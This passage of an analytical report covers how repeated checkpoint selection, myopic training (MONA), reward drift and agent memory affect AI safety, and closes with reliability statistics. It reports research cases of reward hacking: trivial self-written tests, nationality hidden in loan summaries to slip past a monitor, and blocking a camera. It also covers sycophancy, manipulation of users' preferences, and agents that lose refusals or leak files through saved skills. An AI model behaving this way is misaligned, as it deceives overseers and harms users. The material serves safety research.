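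A developer could imitate this method by running a second lineage that selects once a year and comparing its models with those of the quarterly lineage. This would guard against settling too early on one kind of model, but it would do less for safety. In the simulated tasks, waiting longer showed how good a model could become, and the reward measured this directly. Waiting longer would reveal a chatbot's effects on people only if people used it for that long and the developer measured how they were doing.

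### Short horizons as a safeguard

A short horizon can also prevent harm. Suppose a news service rewards its recommendation system for predicting which articles readers will click. The system could learn to predict better, or it could change its readers until they were easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give this example in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, and call any change that a system's behaviour causes in its own future inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Such changes can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents collisions and so has fewer to detect. But if a change is unwanted and would increase the system's reward only later, a system rewarded only for the present click has no incentive to cause it.

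Reinforcement learning normally does give credit for later effects. At each step $t$, it trains a model to choose the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the current situation and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each further step into the future. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the sum and makes training myopic. The drawback is that many useful tasks require planning.

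Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get planning from myopic training. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who could be a person or another model, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, and training maximises

$$r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must not base approval on what the action actually led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives a model no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The model still has an incentive to win approval for its present action, for instance by making it look better than it is.

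"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two settings use a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, trained with the same rewards under both methods. Ordinary training passes reward from the second step back to the first, and MONA does not.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge rewarded correct tests without checking whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer, which made the code easy to write. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. MONA produced lower measured reward but better programs.

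In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was favourable. For an English applicant with the same finances, it emphasised how little money was left. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

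The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task after one box, but the agent could block its view with another box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from a neural-network version. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath also re-ran a simpler version without neural networks, but did not repeat the full neural-network training.

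### What a short horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect a model trained with MONA to earn less reward than an ordinarily trained one, because it can't learn strategies that look pointless to the overseer but turn out well. Their example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Because of this expected loss of reward, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. In the programming experiment, however, the model that earned less reward wrote better code, so a loss in measured reward can be misleading.

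The results also depend on how accurate the approval is. In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval signal. The noisier the signal, the longer the horizon the agent needed to solve the task, but if the horizon was too long, the agent blocked the camera again. Even with a lot of noise, they still found a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

Heath replaced perfect approval with approval from simple statistical models trained on examples. The best version never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has few chances to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once.

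For a developer choosing among chatbots, a more important limit is that MONA does not prevent bad actions that are rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. A flattering reply gets a thumbs up right away, so the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have become sycophantic even under fully myopic training.

The protection also fails if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried a version in which a frozen copy of the model finished each task and the result served as approval for the summary. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the summary again, this time for the frozen copy to pick up. Basing approval on results brings back the incentive that MONA removes, even though it may seem more objective than relying on an overseer's opinion.

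### When selection undoes a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues chose hyperparameters that worked for both methods and did not tune them for a particular score, so their experiments had little or no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues examined what an outer loop can do. They built two tests in which a model could give up some immediate reward to change its environment in its own favour. A model passed if it ignored this opportunity, as myopic training should make it do.

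In one test, the model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the model guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The model can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger one now.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a model plays against its own previous action. It can cooperate or defect, with these rewards:

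| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Each row shows that cooperating costs 1/2 immediately. Each column shows that having cooperated on the previous step adds 1. A model that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A model that switches from cooperating to defecting gets 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on. An extra act of cooperation therefore changes the discounted total by

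$$-\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$$

which is positive only if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. With $\gamma = 0$, a model should learn to defect, and in this test defecting counts as a pass. The word "cooperate" is misleading here, because it stands for any present sacrifice that makes the future environment more rewarding, including manipulation of users.

Models trained with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop to tune the learning rate, without changing the rewards or the myopic inner loop. It scored each model by its reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations, the models often learned to cooperate. In the prediction test, the outer loop also often led models to accept errors now in exchange for easier predictions later.

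A short calculation shows how the two loops can pull in opposite directions. Suppose a model cooperates with a steady probability $c$. It then also cooperated on the previous step with probability $c$, so its expected reward is

$$c - \frac{c}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{c-1}{2}$$

The inner loop treats the previous action as fixed, so it accounts only for the penalty for cooperating, $-c/2$, and pushes $c$ down. The outer loop compares whole models, each in an environment shaped by its own past actions. Models with a higher $c$ score higher, so selection pushes $c$ up.

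Shorter intervals and larger populations both made failure more common. Krueger and colleagues explain that short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act and leave the inner loop fewer steps in which to push the models back towards defection. A larger population is more likely to include a model that cooperates unusually often, and selection can then spread that behaviour. The effect needed both short intervals and a large population, and it was much weaker in populations of 10 than in populations of 100 or 1,000.

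The failures persisted even at an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon was as short as the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation, since a model that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and is receiving the benefit. They checked this with two other methods. The first, an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, produced cooperation only at intervals longer than one step. The second was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers started it from a specially chosen state and memory. Setting $\gamma$ to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour, even without selection.

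In Krueger and colleagues' worked example for an interval of one step, five models all cooperate and get 0. When one switches to defecting, it gets 1/2, so selection replaces another model with a copy of it. On the next step the copy gets 1/2, because the model it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues describe this as a cycle that repeats, but by the reward table both defectors get −1/2 one step later. The cooperators still get 0, so selection begins to replace the defectors with cooperators.

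A newly released chatbot could likewise benefit from the trust users placed in earlier models. If it exploits that trust, it may still score well for a round before trust declines. A developer who selects again before the decline would choose the wrong model.

### Swapping environments, and a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every step. A model that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next model that arrives. In the formula above, the previous action now comes from another model. If the models cooperate with average probability $\bar{c}$, the expected reward of one that cooperates with probability $c$ becomes

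$$\bar{c} - \frac{c}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

so a model that cooperates more than the others scores lower. Context swapping brought undesirable behaviour close to the level without an outer loop in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where models still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The team then built a more realistic environment, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic. It also changed how often they used the service, depending on how much the topic interested them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would choose. In half of the trials, an outer loop compared 20 networks every 10 steps and copied the more accurate ones. The loop adjusted no hyperparameters, so it was close to plain checkpoint selection.

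The outer loop made the networks accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and sped up the change in who used the service. A single type of reader usually dominated after a few hundred steps, with or without the outer loop. Among networks with the same accuracy, selection was associated with larger changes above about 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong networks can exploit the opportunity. If so, the problem could grow as models improve.

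The influence on readers was built into the simulation, so the results don't show how strongly real news services change people. The pattern also held only when the mix of readers changed faster than their interests and all types of reader were about equally common at the start. Still, the simulation shows that selecting for accuracy can increase a system's influence on its users, even though influence is not part of the score.

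Here, context swapping had no clear effect on the changes in readers when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mostly made learning harder. The copies of the simulated service had developed different readerships, so a network that had learned to serve one was poorly prepared for the next. Swapping could cause the same problem for a chatbot that adapts to its users through memory.

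### Choosing an interval and a horizon

Krueger's results may not mean that the developer in the running example should select less often, because they come from models that kept their own environment from one round to the next. The developer tests all 20 candidates on randomly chosen users who have been using the same released model, so no candidate starts with users it has shaped itself. Random assignment therefore has part of the effect of context swapping, and a candidate gains only from influence that improves its results during its own test.

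The length of the test then matters. Suppose each candidate plays the cooperate-or-defect game for $L$ steps, starting from the same previous action, and the developer adds up the rewards. Let $s$ be 1 if the previous model cooperated and 0 if it defected. A candidate that always cooperates gets a total of $s - 1$, and one that always defects gets $s - L/2$. Defecting wins when $L$ is 1, the two tie when $L$ is 2, and cooperating wins at any greater length. Under random assignment, a longer test therefore gives more reward for influence over the environment.

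A one-week test is long enough to reward some kinds of influence over users. If flattery on Monday brings a user back on Thursday, the flattering candidate scores better, even if training rewarded it only for single replies. Meta's procedure for its social chatbots had this structure, with seven-day engagement tests. This does not show that selection made those chatbots manipulative, but rewarding only single replies in training would not have been enough to prevent that.

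A six-month test could reveal harms that a one-week test misses. But if the developer scores candidates by return visits, the longer test would also reward models for making users dependent on them over several months. A longer test improves safety only if candidates score lower when users come to harm.

Lengthening the round without lengthening the test reduces the number of selections. If the developer chose once a year instead of every quarter, five years would contain 5 rounds instead of 20. By the earlier formula $R\,\rho\,m_N$, a correlation of −0.2 between score and safety would then lower safety by about 1.9 standard deviations instead of 7.5. If the correlation were positive, the gain in safety would shrink by the same factor. The developer would also observe each released model for a full year before replacing it, long enough to notice a harm that appears in the eighth month.

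The results for MONA suggest using an automatic score that covers only a short period and having people judge the long-term effects. Before each release, experts could assess how a candidate model's behaviour would affect someone who used it for a year, without using its engagement figures. The experts could be wrong, and they would miss any harm that nobody had thought of. But a candidate could not improve the experts' rating by making users dependent, as it could in a long test scored by return visits.

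## How the reward changes from one release to the next

The formula for repeated selection, $R\,\rho\,m_N$, assumes that the correlation $\rho$ between reward and long-run safety stays the same for all 20 rounds. Suppose it starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.03 every round, reaching zero in the eleventh and turning negative after that. After ten rounds, the lineage is about 3.1 standard deviations safer than an average first-round candidate. After twenty, it is only 0.6 standard deviations safer, and each further release makes it less safe. The developer might not notice, because the selected checkpoint would still score high every quarter.

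A reward can drift between releases for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The developer may change the reward's components, the reward model may have to score outputs unlike those it was trained on, users' preferences may change, or one model's output may become training data for the next.

### Changes the developer makes

A developer may add a signal to the reward, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings for GPT-4o, or change the weights of existing ones. Take a score $w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$ made of two signals that are on the same scale and uncorrelated with each other. If their correlations with safety are $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the combined score has the correlation

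$$\rho = \frac{w_1\rho_1 + w_2\rho_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

Suppose benchmark results correlate with safety at 0.3 and user approval at −0.2. If the reward weights them equally, its correlation with safety, $\rho$, is 0.07. Doubling the weight on approval lowers $\rho$ to −0.04, so a routine adjustment can switch selection from improving safety to reducing it.

The balance between signals can also shift while the formula stays the same, because a signal affects the choice only to the extent that the candidates differ on it. Once all 20 candidates score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the choice depends on the other signals. A developer whose benchmarks saturate one after another will gradually end up selecting mostly by user approval.

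### Outputs the reward model has not seen

When a language model is trained against a reward model, it starts to produce replies unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model scores these less reliably. The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the newest model's replies, retrain the reward model, and then train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. It had 7 billion parameters, while most of the proxy reward models had 70 million and the language model had 410 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

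Repeated rounds of training reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the language model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence when training restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold reward remained. The best procedure pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted training from the original model each time. When training continued from the latest model instead, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

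The developer in the running example also continues from the latest model, so a fault encouraged by one round's reward model could persist even after the developer fixes that reward model. Restarting from an older model avoids this but loses some of the gains from later training. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of earlier parameters. Performance then improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised runs could not recover. Their models were small, and their gold judge's preferences stayed fixed, so the experiment covers only this one cause of drift.

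### Users whose preferences change

Human judges do change, and the model they are judging may be part of the reason. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning by letting the reward depend on the user's state of mind $u$, which the system's actions can alter. A system that adds up ratings as they arrive then maximises

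$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{u_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $u_t$ the user's state of mind at that step, and $H$ the number of steps.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he rates this −100. Seeing the material turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates it +100. If doing nothing earns zero, showing him the material at every step earns

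$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

which is positive whenever $H$ is above 2. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a user can change once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, causing the change pays off over a long enough horizon.

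Retraining the reward model does not necessarily help. Once Bob is a believer, he asks for more of the same, and a reward model trained on his current ratings correctly predicts that he wants it. If the developer instead kept the original reward model, and had trained it when Bob was already a believer, the system would keep pulling him back to that belief even after he changed his mind.

Shortening the horizon only partly helps, because it can encourage clickbait, which gains clicks today but loses readers' trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. One allows the system to act only if the user, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this rules out any action. Most of the others can still reward harmful influence.

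These examples are invented, so they aren't evidence of how much chatbots change people in practice, but they show that ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether a change is harmful. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could represent influence people would welcome, such as a tutor's. A developer who sees approval rise over several releases therefore needs other evidence that users are better off.

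### When users' choices become training data

People tend to share a chatbot's good answers and discard the rest. Some shared answers end up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-3.5 was trained partly on web pages written after GPT-3's release, including text that people had produced with GPT-3. They prove that fine-tuning on outputs users have kept is a form of reinforcement learning.

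Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if the user keeps the reply and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Discarded replies contribute nothing, because their reward is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept replies lowers a loss $L$, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over those replies. If users keep $N_+$ out of $N$ replies, the gradient that REINFORCE estimates from them is

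$$\widehat{\nabla J} = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla L$$

The first of three propositions is that REINFORCE and fine-tuning move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size, because REINFORCE raises $J$ and fine-tuning lowers $L$.

Proposition 2 covers training data that also includes kept replies from an earlier model. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the data that these make up, and let $q$ be the probability that the earlier model would write a given reply, divided by the probability that the current model would. Fine-tuning then works like REINFORCE with an effective reward for each kept reply proportional to

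$$1 + \lambda\,(q - 1)$$

(To be exact, $q$ also needs a constant to correct for how often users keep each model's replies.) If half the data comes from the earlier model and users keep both models' replies equally often, a reply that the earlier model was four times as likely as the new one to write counts 2.5 times as much as a reply that both were equally likely to write. This weighting pulls the new model back towards old habits that users liked. It follows that repeatedly releasing a model and fine-tuning the next one on the outputs users kept is a special case of REINFORCE with an implicit binary reward (Proposition 3).

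Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on planning puzzles with Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: restacking blocks (Blocksworld), scheduling Mars robots (Rovers) and pushing boxes through a maze (Sokoban). In place of users, a program kept only correct plans, and only the shortest one for each task. Each generation trained on the kept plans of all earlier generations. The table gives the average number of tasks solved over three runs, including a version for Blocksworld that also trained on incorrect plans:

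| Generation | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban | Blocksworld, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 41.0 | 32.6 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 131.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 201.0 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 206.6 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 192.3 | 93.7 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 205.6 | 96.6 | 79.3 |

Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. The fifth Blocksworld generation trained on 356 filtered plans and solved almost twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version, which trained on 4,017 plans. Later generations found longer plans, of up to about 35 steps in Blocksworld compared with about 20 for the original model. The researchers tested the models on the same tasks that supplied the training data. However, memorization does not explain the gains, because the fifth generation solved fewer than half as many tasks as it had seen solutions for.

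The experiment measured planning skill, not safety. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the unwritten reward could work against a model's safety training, and that any bias in what people keep could build up over generations. This is plausible because their proof holds for any rule for choosing which replies to keep. The program in the experiment accepted only correct plans, but users may also keep a reply because it flatters them or supports a false belief, and fine-tuning would reinforce those replies just as effectively.

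### When several models learn from one another

Earlier theory predicted that when a single model retrains on its own output, adding more human-curated data would bring it steadily closer to its users' preferences. But the web contains the output of many companies' models, chosen by users with different tastes. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that the prediction can fail when two models train partly on each other's output.

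Let $J$ be the average reward that a model's own users give it once both models have stopped changing, and let $\kappa$ be the share of curated data in its training. A small increase in that share changes $J$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \kappa} = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,\langle g,\; S\,c\rangle$$

Here $g$ is the change in parameters that would improve $J$ fastest, and $c$ is the direction in which the curated data pushes the parameters. The matrix $S$ describes how feedback between the two models distorts that push. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Curation helps if $c$ is close enough to $g$ and the distortion is mild. It does harm if the people who chose the data had a different goal, or if the feedback turns a helpful push into a harmful one.

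In a small worked example, $g = (1, 0)$ and $c = (1, -1)$ point in broadly the same direction. But the feedback changes $c$ to $(-0.5, -2.5)$, so more curation makes the model worse. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because its two models would never settle. Under its own update rule, part of any deviation from the stable point grows by a factor of about 1.64 every two rounds. A larger simulation provides better evidence that more curation can do harm. When the two models were strongly linked, more curation for one lowered the other's reward, even though the curated data pushed in a helpful direction.

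Zhang, Wei and Zhang also trained two image generators, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool colours. Half of each round's 8,000 training images were real and half were curated synthetic ones. They then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's data, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%. The extra images raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool model. With a larger share from the cool model, they lowered the reward in one setting and made little difference in another. In a test where small language models trained only on data from each other's task, their performance on their own task barely changed, so it is unclear how much this matters for chatbots.

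When a developer collects text from the web, other companies' users help to set the reward. The developer can limit those users' influence by keeping a large share of real data in the mix.

### Agents that change after release

Some agents save notes or procedures from past tasks and use them later, so their behaviour can drift between releases without any change to the model's parameters. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of software problems. After it built up this memory, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another example, a customer-service agent remembered that refunds had earned good feedback and began offering them to people who hadn't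 asked.

Experience can also weaken a habit that a model learned in training. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it experience with easy problems, where a correct answer earned 0.5 points with the tool and 1.0 without it. After five rounds, the model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%. The untrained version's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so it ended up more accurate than the trained one. Tool use is not a safety behaviour, but a safety habit could fade in the same way if it lowered the agent's reward on most tasks.

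Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save reusable procedures, called skills. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and to save it as the team's standard. Later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent again installs the script that leaks the files. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All of them saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Learning made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17, so a developer who ranked the methods by usefulness would have missed the danger. The rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious.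 For one agent, checking skills when it saved them and again when it retrieved them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

A developer who releases such an agent should therefore retest it during the quarter with its accumulated memory and skills, because testing the checkpoint alone would not show these changes.

### A procedure for detecting drift

Selecting by old scores can keep an unsafe version in service even when a better one is available. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check whether an action is permitted. Some rewrites saved time by storing and reusing an earlier permission. This was safe until the researchers added a rule letting someone else withdraw the permission. When programs were selected by their old scores, 22 of 48 runs kept an unsafe program, although each of those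 runs had a correct one in its archive. After the team rescored the archive with current tests, none of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on those tests, but 3 were unsafe on a separate set.

A developer can apply the same principle to a reward:

1. Save a fixed set of outputs, for example 2,000 replies from several releases, including flattering, evasive and dangerous ones. Never train on them.
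2. Rescore the whole set with each new version of the reward. Since the outputs stay the same, any change in their ranking comes from the reward. Check the top scorers separately, because selection depends on them and an average can hide changes there.
3. Ask fresh raters, who have not used the product, to judge the fixed set and a sample of the latest outputs without knowing which release wrote them. Ask regular users to do the same.
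4. Re-estimate the correlation between the reward and a safety measure that plays no part in it, such as expert assessments.
5. Compare every release with the first one as well as with the one before it.

The pattern of results can suggest a cause:

| Cause of drift | What the developer would probably see |
|---|---|
| Changed signals or weights | The new reward ranks the fixed outputs differently, but raters do not |
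| Unfamiliar outputs | The reward agrees with raters on the fixed set but not on the latest outputs |
| Changed users | Regular users judge the fixed outputs differently than before, and differently from fresh raters |
| Recycled outputs | The model moves away from the first release in ways the written reward does not favour |

The table is only a starting point, because several causes can act at once and fresh raters' opinions may change with the wider culture. Automatic measures can help people decide where to look, but people still have to judge whether a change is harmful. *SAHOO* (2026), for instance, proposes a "Goal Drift Index" that combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and distribution of a system's outputs.

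The fourth step needs many replies. With 2,000 replies, a fall in the correlation from 0.30 to 0.20 is more than three standard errors, while with 20 candidates it would be about a third of a standard error. But selection depends on the correlation across candidates, which can differ from the correlation across single replies. The developer should therefore also record a safety result for every candidate, including the rejected ones, and pool these results over several rounds.

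Comparison with the first release matters because small changes add up. Suppose the developer accepts a new reward if its scores on the fixed set correlate with the previous reward's scores at 0.95 or more. If every new reward just meets this limit and the changes are independent, the correlation with the original reward after 20 rounds is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the changes are also unrelated to safety, a correlation of 0.30 between reward and safety falls to about 0.11. It could become negative if the changes tend to favour unsafe behaviour.

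Small losses in safe behaviour can also add up from one release to the next. Suppose the original model handles 95% of dangerous requests safely, and the developer rejects any release that does more than one percentage point worse than the last. If each release loses 0.8 points, all 20 releases pass, but the last one handles only 79% of these requests safely and gives more than four times as many unsafe replies as the original. A second rule, rejecting any release more than three points below the original, would stop the decline at the fourth release. Comparing with the original also makes the decline easier to measure. With 2,000 test requests per model, a 0.8-point difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, while the 8 points lost over ten releases are about nine.

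After detecting a fault, the developer still has to take the model out of service. In 14 cases from another test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the program in use and both proposed replacements all failed the safety check. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running every time, while going back to the original restored safety every time. But the original can also be unsafe, since a change in the rules can make every earlier version wrong. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the version it restored was sycophantic too. Developers should therefore retest the original under current conditions before using it as a standard or a fallback.

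## How much failure-free running would show that a model is safe

If a developer tests a release and sees no serious harm, that is some evidence that the model rarely causes it. The evidence is stronger the longer the model ran and the more closely the test resembled later use. Reliability engineers worked out the statistics decades ago for software that controls dangerous machinery, and found that showing such software to be safe required very long failure-free runs.

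### The limit set by a clean record

If a model causes serious failures at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that it runs for $t$ years without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The usual 95% upper limit on $\lambda$ is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's yearly failure rate is about three divided by the number of years it has run without a failure. Ten failure-free years, for example, support only the claim that the rate is below about 0.3 a year.

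A developer who wants a 99% chance of no serious failure in five years needs $e^{-5\lambda}$ to be at least 0.99, so the failure rate $\lambda$ can be at most about 0.002 a year. Showing this with 95% confidence requires running the model for about 1,490 years without a serious failure. If one serious failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 2,360 years.

The 1,490 years are 298 times the five years the developer wants to vouch for, and this ratio is the same whether the developer counts years, conversations or tasks. The ratio is the main obstacle because the calculation above covers only one copy of the model, and the test has to grow with the number of copies. If a thousand copies will serve customers for five years, and the developer wants a 99% chance that none of them fails seriously, the test has to cover 1.49 million copy-years. That is hundreds of times the product's entire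 use, and nobody runs a test that large.

Under this rule, even a short trial with no failures leaves many later failures possible. In the running example, suppose each candidate serves 10% of users, the share Meta typically gave each arm of its tests, for one week. The winner then serves everyone for a 13-week quarter, which is 130 times as much use. If the winner had no serious failures in its trial, the 95% upper limit on the expected number during the quarter is $3 \times 130 = 390$.

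### What engineers concluded about critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that statistical testing would take far too long to establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate its reliability, and that the requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they explained that their work was prompted by the requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

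The target of 0.002 failures a year is about 230 times looser but still hard to reach. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 nonetheless highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical class of systems, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

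A common response to these limits is to add redundancy, such as a second model that checks the first one's actions. If the first model attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and the checker misses one attempt in 1,000, harm should get through once in 10 million tasks. This assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to the kind of harm the first model attempts. Butler and Finelli found problems with the corresponding assumption for software, that separately written programs fail independently. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily fail to recognize the same harms. Without the assumption, the developer has to test the two models together, and needs about 30 million tasks without a failure to support the same rate.

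### A thousand copies for eighteen months

AI developers can run many copies of a model side by side. A thousand copies running for eighteen months add up to 1,500 years, slightly more than the worked example requires. But this counts as 1,500 years of evidence only if the copies fail independently and their risk stays constant.

Copies of a model that receive unrelated inputs provide independent trials, even though they share parameters. But some events reach every copy at once, such as a newly published trick for getting past safety training, a change in the law, or a faulty update to a tool that all the copies use. If only such an event can trigger a fault, a thousand copies running over the same eighteen months provide just 1.5 years of evidence about it. The limit on the fault's rate is then $3/1.5$, or 2 a year instead of 0.002.

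Risk that grows with running time causes a different problem. Suppose the total risk a copy has accumulated after $t$ years is proportional to $t^k$, where $k = 1$ means a constant rate. If $N$ copies each run for $t$ years without a failure, the 95% limit on the chance that a copy fails within $T$ years is

$$1 - \exp\left[-\frac{3}{N}\left(\frac{T}{t}\right)^{k}\right]$$

The table applies this to $T = 5$ and two tests with almost the same total running time:

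| How the failure rate changes | 1,000 copies for 18 months | 78,000 copies for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ($k=1$) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Proportional to running time ($k=2$) | 3.3% | 93% |
| Proportional to its square ($k=3$) | 10.5% | nearly 100% |

Running more copies can therefore replace running them for longer only if the failure rate is constant. Both tests would miss a fault that first appears after two years.

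Running time in itself may hardly matter for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, but it does matter for agents that keep notes. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had built up a memory. A developer could clear each copy's memory every week, so that a one-week test covers the whole range of running times. This would make a short test much more informative, but it would also make the agent somewhat less useful and wouldn't help with changes in the outside world.

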